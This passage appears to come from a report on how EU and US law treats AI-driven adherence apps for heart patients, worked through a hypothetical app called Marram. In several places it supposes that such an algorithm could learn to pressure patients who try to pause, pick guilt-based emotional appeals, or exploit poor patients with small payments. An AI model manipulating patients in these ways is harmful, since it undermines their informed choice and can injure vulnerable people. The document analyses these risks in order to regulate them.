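A programme can also show patients why they got a message. A link under Ruth's nine o'clock suggestion could say, "You often walk after morning messages, and you have not had one since Friday." This answers the objection that the influence is hidden only if the explanation is true. A true explanation is possible for a simple bandit but much harder for a language model that chose its own wording. *Nudge and the manipulation of choice* argues that a nudge is not necessarily acceptable just because its designers would be willing to defend it in public. For example, a company may be happy to defend its methods at a conference while patients don't know it is using them.

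Leaving an adherence programme should be as easy as staying in it. Susser and colleagues describe messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, asking whether they were sure and urging them to make more money. An adherence app could put similar pressure on a patient who taps "pause", and an algorithm rewarded for keeping users active would probably learn to do so. One confirmation is enough to catch a mistaken tap. The app should also offer "I have decided to stop this treatment" as a separate choice, because a pause implies that the prompts will return.

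Teaching patients to manage their own behaviour reduces the need for others to influence them. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (Taniar, King and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies and grouped them by how the nudging worked. Of these, 23 used one-way nudges such as messages and warnings, 14 relied on interaction with the technology, 4 relied on other people, and 11 used "self-nudging", in which people take an active part in prompting themselves. Nine of the self-nudging studies were about food and only one was about physical activity.

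In cardiac rehabilitation, self-nudging might mean helping a patient notice when they tend to skip a walk, choose their own cue and test whether it works. The patient would know what was influencing them and could keep the habit after deleting the app. The evidence is limited, though. Taniar and colleagues note that studies in this field tend to be short and to include too narrow a range of people. Learning a skill also takes effort that an exhausted patient may not have, and some people would rather have a reminder. A programme could offer both and send fewer reminders as the patient establishes their own routine.

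## How European and US law treats these programmes

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically for adherence programmes. General laws cover parts of them, and which laws apply depends mostly on who supplies the software and what the company says it is for. The same software can be a regulated medical device in one setting and an ordinary consumer app in another.

Marram is a hypothetical app for people recovering from heart attacks. It suggests walks and reminds users to take their pills. A contextual bandit chooses the time and type of each message and the payment for each walk, from nothing to $2. A language model answers questions. Marram also combines steps, heart rate and app use into a "motivation score", which it uses to rank patients for a weekly call from a nurse. A patient named Ruth might get Marram from her hospital, her employer or an app store.

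### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on them are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). A company that violates a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

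The Act covers software that infers from data how to produce its output. This includes Marram's bandit but not a reminder that a programmer has set for eight every morning. Article 5(1)(a) bans such a system only if it meets all the conditions in this table, which applies them to two invented messages.

| Condition | "How about a ten-minute walk?" | "Your daughter needs you. Don't miss your pills" |
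|---|---|---|
| Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Arguably, if an algorithm picked the appeal |
| Materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | No | Possibly |
| Leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Possibly | Possibly |
| Causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Rarely | Rarely |

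Most adherence messages fall outside the ban because they do not meet its last condition, significant harm. Taking a statin as prescribed is not a significant harm, even if the patient does it out of guilt. The ban could apply if Ruth had stopped a blood thinner because of bleeding and the messages led her to restart it. Under Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, harm can be psychological or financial and can build up over time, so months of guilt-inducing messages to a depressed patient might also qualify.

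*Recital 29* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, opens by warning against nudging that "subverts and impairs" people's autonomy. But the Act bans such nudging only when it also involves significant harm, so it permits much of what philosophers call manipulation.

Marram's maker could also argue that it did not "purposefully" manipulate Ruth, because nobody at the company chose to mention her daughter, but this defence is weak. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, and the recital does not require an intention to cause harm. A company that let an algorithm test emotional appeals, saw which ones it favoured and left them running would struggle to argue that the result was accidental.

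Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban also requires that the system distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but not that it use a manipulative technique or impair a decision. This makes it the more relevant ban for Marram's payments. If the software learned that people in severe poverty will walk despite pain for $2, and some of them were injured, being open about the offer would not be a defence.

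### The exception for medical treatment

According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the bans "should not affect lawful practices in the context of medical treatment", which could protect many health programmes. Physical rehabilitation is one of the two examples given. The practices must follow the applicable law and medical standards, such as explicit consent.

If Ruth's hospital prescribes Marram as part of her rehabilitation and she explicitly agrees to its methods, the hospital can rely on this passage. An employer that offers the same app with a page of unread terms has a much weaker case. The passage also has limited legal force, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create an exemption that the articles lack. *Prohibitions on manipulation and persuasion* quotes earlier draft wording that would have exempted systems for "approved therapeutic purposes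 on the basis of specific informed consent", but the adopted Article 5 contains no such clause.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it. By that reasoning, a programme could influence patients covertly as long as it made them healthier. Marram's maker could cite the example but would have to show a real health benefit. Trials of similar prompts have found only small effects.

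### When Marram becomes a medical device in Europe

EU law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being falls outside the definition. Marram is probably a device if its maker says that it helps heart patients complete rehabilitation, but probably not if the maker sells it as a way to be more active.

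Software that informs treatment decisions normally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent "notified body" must assess it before sale. Most other medical software is in class I, and its maker can certify it alone. Marram might stay in class I if it only repeated a physiotherapist's exercise plan, but it would probably need the outside assessment if it decided how hard Ruth should exercise.

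That assessment also determines whether the AI Act treats the device as high-risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device. Its maker must then manage risks, keep logs and allow human oversight. If the system keeps learning, the maker must also guard against biased outputs feeding back into later decisions, as could have happened with SAHELI's call lists.

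None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments did not suspend the bans.

| AI Act rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
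| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for medical devices that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Annex III lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device. One is setting prices for health or life insurance, so the 2027 date would apply to an insurer that used Marram's score to set Ruth's premium. Another is inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Marram infers motivation partly from heart rate, which might count, but this will be uncertain until a regulator or court decides.

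A device already on sale in August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. Marram's weekly policy updates probably wouldn't count as a design change, because learning is part of the design, but adding a language model to an older version probably would. This gives companies a reason to launch early and postpone major changes, including some that would make the product safer.

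The 2028 duties may change. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal that would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. In its June 2026 progress report, the Council of the EU said the proposal needed more work before governments could agree on a position.

The July amendments also let organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. The operator of a European version of SAHELI could therefore check whether some ethnic groups got fewer calls, which ARMMAN can't do for caste or religion. The permission does not oblige organisations to check systems that are not high-risk.

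The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. She would have to rely on other law, including the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and takes account of what a system learns after sale. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but it would not compensate a patient for being manipulated into taking a pill that helped her.

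### Ruth's data and her motivation score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Marram whether or not it is a medical device. Health data get extra protection, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets the category broadly. In 2022 it extended this protection to data that reveal sensitive facts only by inference. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is required. Ruth's refill dates would count as health data, and her motivation score probably would too, since it describes how a heart patient is managing her rehabilitation.

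A programme usually needs the patient's explicit consent to use health data, unless it uses the data for health care under a duty of secrecy. A hospital may therefore be able to run an adherence app for a patient's care without asking for consent under the GDPR, although medical law may still require it. If the app's maker wants to reuse the patient's data to develop a product for insurers, it needs a separate legal basis. When a programme relies on consent, withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

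Under the GDPR, using software to score a patient's motivation is profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something personal about someone. Profiling is legal, but the patient can ask for a copy of the score and challenge inaccurate data behind it. This could help when the software has counted a week in hospital as a loss of interest.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A suggestion to walk at nine is almost certainly too minor to qualify. A decision not to have a nurse call a patient might qualify if the call is a meaningful part of the patient's care.

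Suppose Marram ranks 500 patients and a nurse rings the top 20 without looking further. The ranking itself could count as an automated decision, even if the hospital argues that the nurse makes the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can be an automated decision when others rely on it heavily. If that reasoning applies to Marram's ranking, the hospital would normally need explicit consent or a specific law that allows the practice, because the ranking uses health data. Ruth could also ask for a human to review the result.

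Ruth could also ask for an explanation. In 2025 the court held that people are entitled to know which of their data a system used and how, in terms they can understand. A complicated formula does not meet that standard, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may. For example, the hospital could tell Ruth that she would have been on the list if she had missed two more sessions. This is easy to calculate for a simple ranking.

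### What the FDA leaves alone

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from a product's intended use. Under federal law, software is not a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, also covers low-risk products that refer to certain chronic diseases in approved terms. The FDA does not intend to examine whether these products are devices or whether they meet the rules for devices.

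The guidance allows companies to make such claims about heart disease, among other conditions, but they must say that a healthy lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it. The table shows how different versions of Marram would probably fare.

| What Marram does or claims | Probable position |
|---|---|
| "Helps you walk more" | Not a device |
| "Promotes physical activity, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with heart disease" | The FDA doesn't intend to check it |
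| Reminds Ruth of a pill schedule her doctor has set | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules, under a separate policy on software |
| Shows a nurse whom to call, and why | Possibly not a device |
| Tells Ruth to change her exercise or dose because of a reading | Regulated device |
| "Treats heart disease" | Regulated device |

A company can therefore change how almost identical software is regulated by changing a sentence of advertising. Liu and Liu argue that regulators should judge health chatbots by what users can do with them rather than by how companies market them. That approach would fit Marram, because a walk is equally dangerous for someone with chest pain however the app is marketed.

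The low-risk test does little to address this danger. It excludes products that pierce the skin, are implanted, or use technologies, such as lasers, that may be unsafe without specific controls. An ordinary walking prompt does not obviously fall into any of these categories. The FDA adds that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of ambiguities in the policy, one of which would affect Marram. The guidance permits claims that name a chronic disease, but a passage after its new criteria for sensors excludes products whose advertising or screens refer to specific diseases. A company whose app uses a wristband and mentions heart disease can't be certain which passage the FDA would apply.

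The nurse's list falls under another exclusion, for software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided the clinician can independently check the basis of each recommendation. Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises the FDA's position as a sliding scale: the more of a "black box" the software is to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to call it a device. A list that shows "no steps for eight days, refill overdue" is therefore safer for the company than one that shows only a motivation score. Using continuous heart-rate data could still disqualify the list, because the exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses patterns from medical sensors. The exclusion also doesn't cover advice to patients.

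### The exception tied to ACCESS

Companies can also ask the FDA not to enforce some device rules if they supply organisations in ACCESS, the Medicare experiment that pays partly by results. The FDA expects to accept up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, according to its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The eligible conditions include high blood pressure and artery disease, so Marram could apply if it worked alongside clinician-supervised care and had no potential to cause serious harm.

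Under the pilot, a company might not need authorisation before it offers its device to Medicare patients. The FDA may also agree not to enforce its rules on informed consent and ethics board review, which normally protect patients in clinical trials. Medicare patients could then provide evidence similar to a trial's about an unauthorised device without one or both of these protections, although other laws or a hospital's own policies might still require them.

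In return, the FDA expects manufacturers to collect data on patients' results and eventually apply for authorisation. It may request information such as a plan to reduce risks and a schedule for reporting adverse events. The exception does not cover sales outside ACCESS.

On 22 July, the FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant, a programme from the glucose sensor maker Dexcom that gives patients tailored guidance and "AI insights" to help them change their behaviour. In September, *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026) relayed a report by the news site STAT that generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic had since joined. The pilot is already testing software that influences patients, and its success as a safety measure will depend on how thoroughly companies look for harm.

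### Updates after clearance

A regulated device normally needs a new FDA review if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Repeating that review would be unworkable for software that updates its policy every week. Since 2022, federal law has let companies get changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the company will test and release them.

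Marram's plan might let the algorithm adjust the probability of each approved message between 10% and 90%, with at most two prompts a day. The plan would also set out the checks for each weekly update and the conditions for restoring the previous version. The algorithm could then keep learning within those limits, but a new reward, a new group of patients or a new coach would probably need another review. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning.

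Such a plan suits a bandit that chooses from a short list of actions, but a language model that writes new text has no such list. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess devices that use generative AI before and after they go on sale. The telemedicine lobby group ATA Action responded by calling for wider use of change control plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The FDA's paper sets no rules, so developers still have to work out with the agency which changes a plan can cover.

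These plans also do not help patients whose app counts as a wellness product. The app's maker can change the algorithm, the goal and the messages at any time without telling the FDA.

### Medical privacy law and the FTC

Liu and Liu explain that the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), generally applies only to certain health organisations and the companies that work for them. Many Americans wrongly assume that federal law protects all their medical information. If Ruth's hospital provides Marram, HIPAA covers the data the app handles for the hospital, but it usually doesn't apply if she downloads the app herself, even though the app collects the same data.

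HIPAA also does little to limit persuasion. A hospital can use Ruth's records to send her messages about her treatment without separate permission. A drug company can pay for reminders about a medicine she already takes, as long as the payment reasonably reflects the cost of sending them. This limit keeps a pharmacy from making a large profit on each reminder, but the drug company can still profit from the refill.

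For consumer apps, the main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches, including sharing that users did not authorise. Several of its cases involved businesses much like Marram's:

- GoodRx, a drug discount service, paid $1.5 million in 2023 after the FTC accused it of sharing users' medicines and health conditions with advertising companies despite promising not to.
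- BetterHelp, an online counselling service, paid $7.8 million for refunds over similar accusations the same year.
- Cerebral, a mental health company, agreed in 2024 to pay more than $7 million. The FTC said that it had exposed the data of nearly 3.2 million people and made subscriptions hard to cancel.
- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million in 2022 over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without proper parental permission. It also had to destroy any algorithms built with those data.

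The WW settlement matters most for a learning system, because deleting data does not remove what an algorithm has already learned from them. If Marram's maker trained its policy on data it had no right to use, the FTC could seek to have the policy destroyed along with the data.

These cases concern data, billing and broken promises, not the ethics of persuasive messages. The FTC could still act if Marram falsely told Ruth that most patients like her refill on time. It could also argue that a hidden appeal to guilt is unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. This test is close to the European requirement of significant harm, and most messages would be lawful under it. The FTC's general power also does not usually cover genuine non-profits, which include many hospitals.

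State laws fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and lets residents sue. Marram's motivation score would probably be better protected in Washington than in a state without such a law.

### Consent to automated texts

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act requires consent for certain automated calls and texts to mobile phones. In 2021, the Supreme Court limited the law's definition of an autodialler to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Software that texts a list of enrolled patients usually doesn't meet that definition, which means much of the law's consent requirement no longer applies to it. Calls with a recorded or AI-generated voice still generally need consent, whatever equipment makes them.

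Where the law requires consent, patients can withdraw it by any reasonable means, including texting STOP. Since April 2025, the sender has had up to ten business days to comply. At two messages a day, a patient could receive 20 or more after asking for them to stop.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets health providers send certain urgent messages, such as prescription notices, without consent, but no more than one a day and three a week, and only if they cost the recipient nothing. The limit doesn't apply to patients who have agreed to more. These rules cover texts and calls but not notifications inside an app, so Marram could avoid them by sending its prompts through the app.

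### Rewards from an employer

US law regulates Marram's payments most closely when they come through an employer's health plan. If the plan pays people to walk, it may offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage. It must also provide another way to earn the reward for anyone who can't safely walk because of a medical condition. Someone told to rest after a heart attack could therefore still earn it. An ordinary app that pays people to walk need not offer this alternative.

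The full reward must also be available to everyone in a similar position. An algorithm that offers Ruth 50 cents and Omar $2 for the same walk is hard to reconcile with that requirement. If employers adopt personalised payments through their health plans, the first legal challenge they face may be over this requirement.

The Americans with Disabilities Act also restricts employers' wellness programmes, which can ask for medical information only if taking part is voluntary. Marram asks about symptoms and records heart rate, so this rule would probably apply to it. In 2016, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, decided that a programme could still be voluntary if it offered incentives of up to 30% of the cost of one person's health insurance. If that insurance cost $9,000 a year, for example, an employee who kept her medical data private could lose $2,700.

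AARP, which represents older Americans, sued, and in *AARP v. EEOC* (2017) a federal judge in Washington, DC, found that the EEOC had not adequately explained why a person facing a loss that large was making a voluntary choice. The agency had borrowed the 30% figure from health insurance rules written for a different purpose, and had not properly considered how the sum would affect people on low incomes. The judge first left the rule in place so that the EEOC could revise it, then cancelled its incentive provisions, effective 1 January 2019.

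The judge did not hold that 30% was always coercive or set a lower limit. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial rewards, such as a water bottle, for many programmes that collect medical information, but it withdrew the proposal within weeks, leaving employers without a clear figure. Yale University charged some employees $25 a week if they did not take part in its wellness programme, and in 2022 it settled a lawsuit over the charge for $1.29 million. A few dollars a week from Marram would carry much less legal risk than a premium increase of $2,700, but no rule guarantees that it is safe.

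A separate law on genetic information bars employers from paying workers to reveal their family's medical history. Marram could reward Ruth for walking, but her employer could not pay her to say whether her parents had heart disease.

### Which harms the law reaches

In this table, "professional duty" means what clinicians owe their patients under medical standards and negligence law. "Contract" means the terms a hospital, insurer or employer negotiates with the software supplier.

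| Harm | European Union | United States | Left mainly to contract or professional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misreads silence | GDPR duty to keep data accurate; device rules, if it is a device | FDA rules, if it is a regulated device | Checking on the patient before escalating |
| App use rises but health doesn't | Clinical evidence for devices | FDA review for some devices; FTC action against false claims | The choice of reward and what the vendor gets paid for |
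| Too many prompts | Right to withdraw consent, where the programme relies on it | Opt-outs for some texts and calls | Frequency limits and rest days |
| Unfair sharing of nurse calls | GDPR limits on automated decisions; discrimination law; AI Act duties from 2028 for some devices | Discrimination law, especially for providers that take federal money | Priority for the patients with the greatest need |
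| Pressure from payments | AI Act ban, if exploitation causes significant harm | Limits on employers and their health plans | Payments outside work and pauses during illness |
| Unsafe advice | Device rules and product liability | FDA rules for regulated devices; state injury law | Symptom checks and handover to a clinician |
| Software faults | Incident reporting for devices; AI Act logs from 2028 for some | Incident reporting for regulated devices | Fallbacks, and staff on nights and weekends |
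| Hidden or guilt-based influence | AI Act ban, if it causes significant harm | FTC action, if deceptive or substantially harmful | Telling patients how the software chooses messages, and respecting a refusal |
| Data shared for other purposes | GDPR | HIPAA, the FTC or state law, depending on who holds the data | Limits on what the vendor may reuse |
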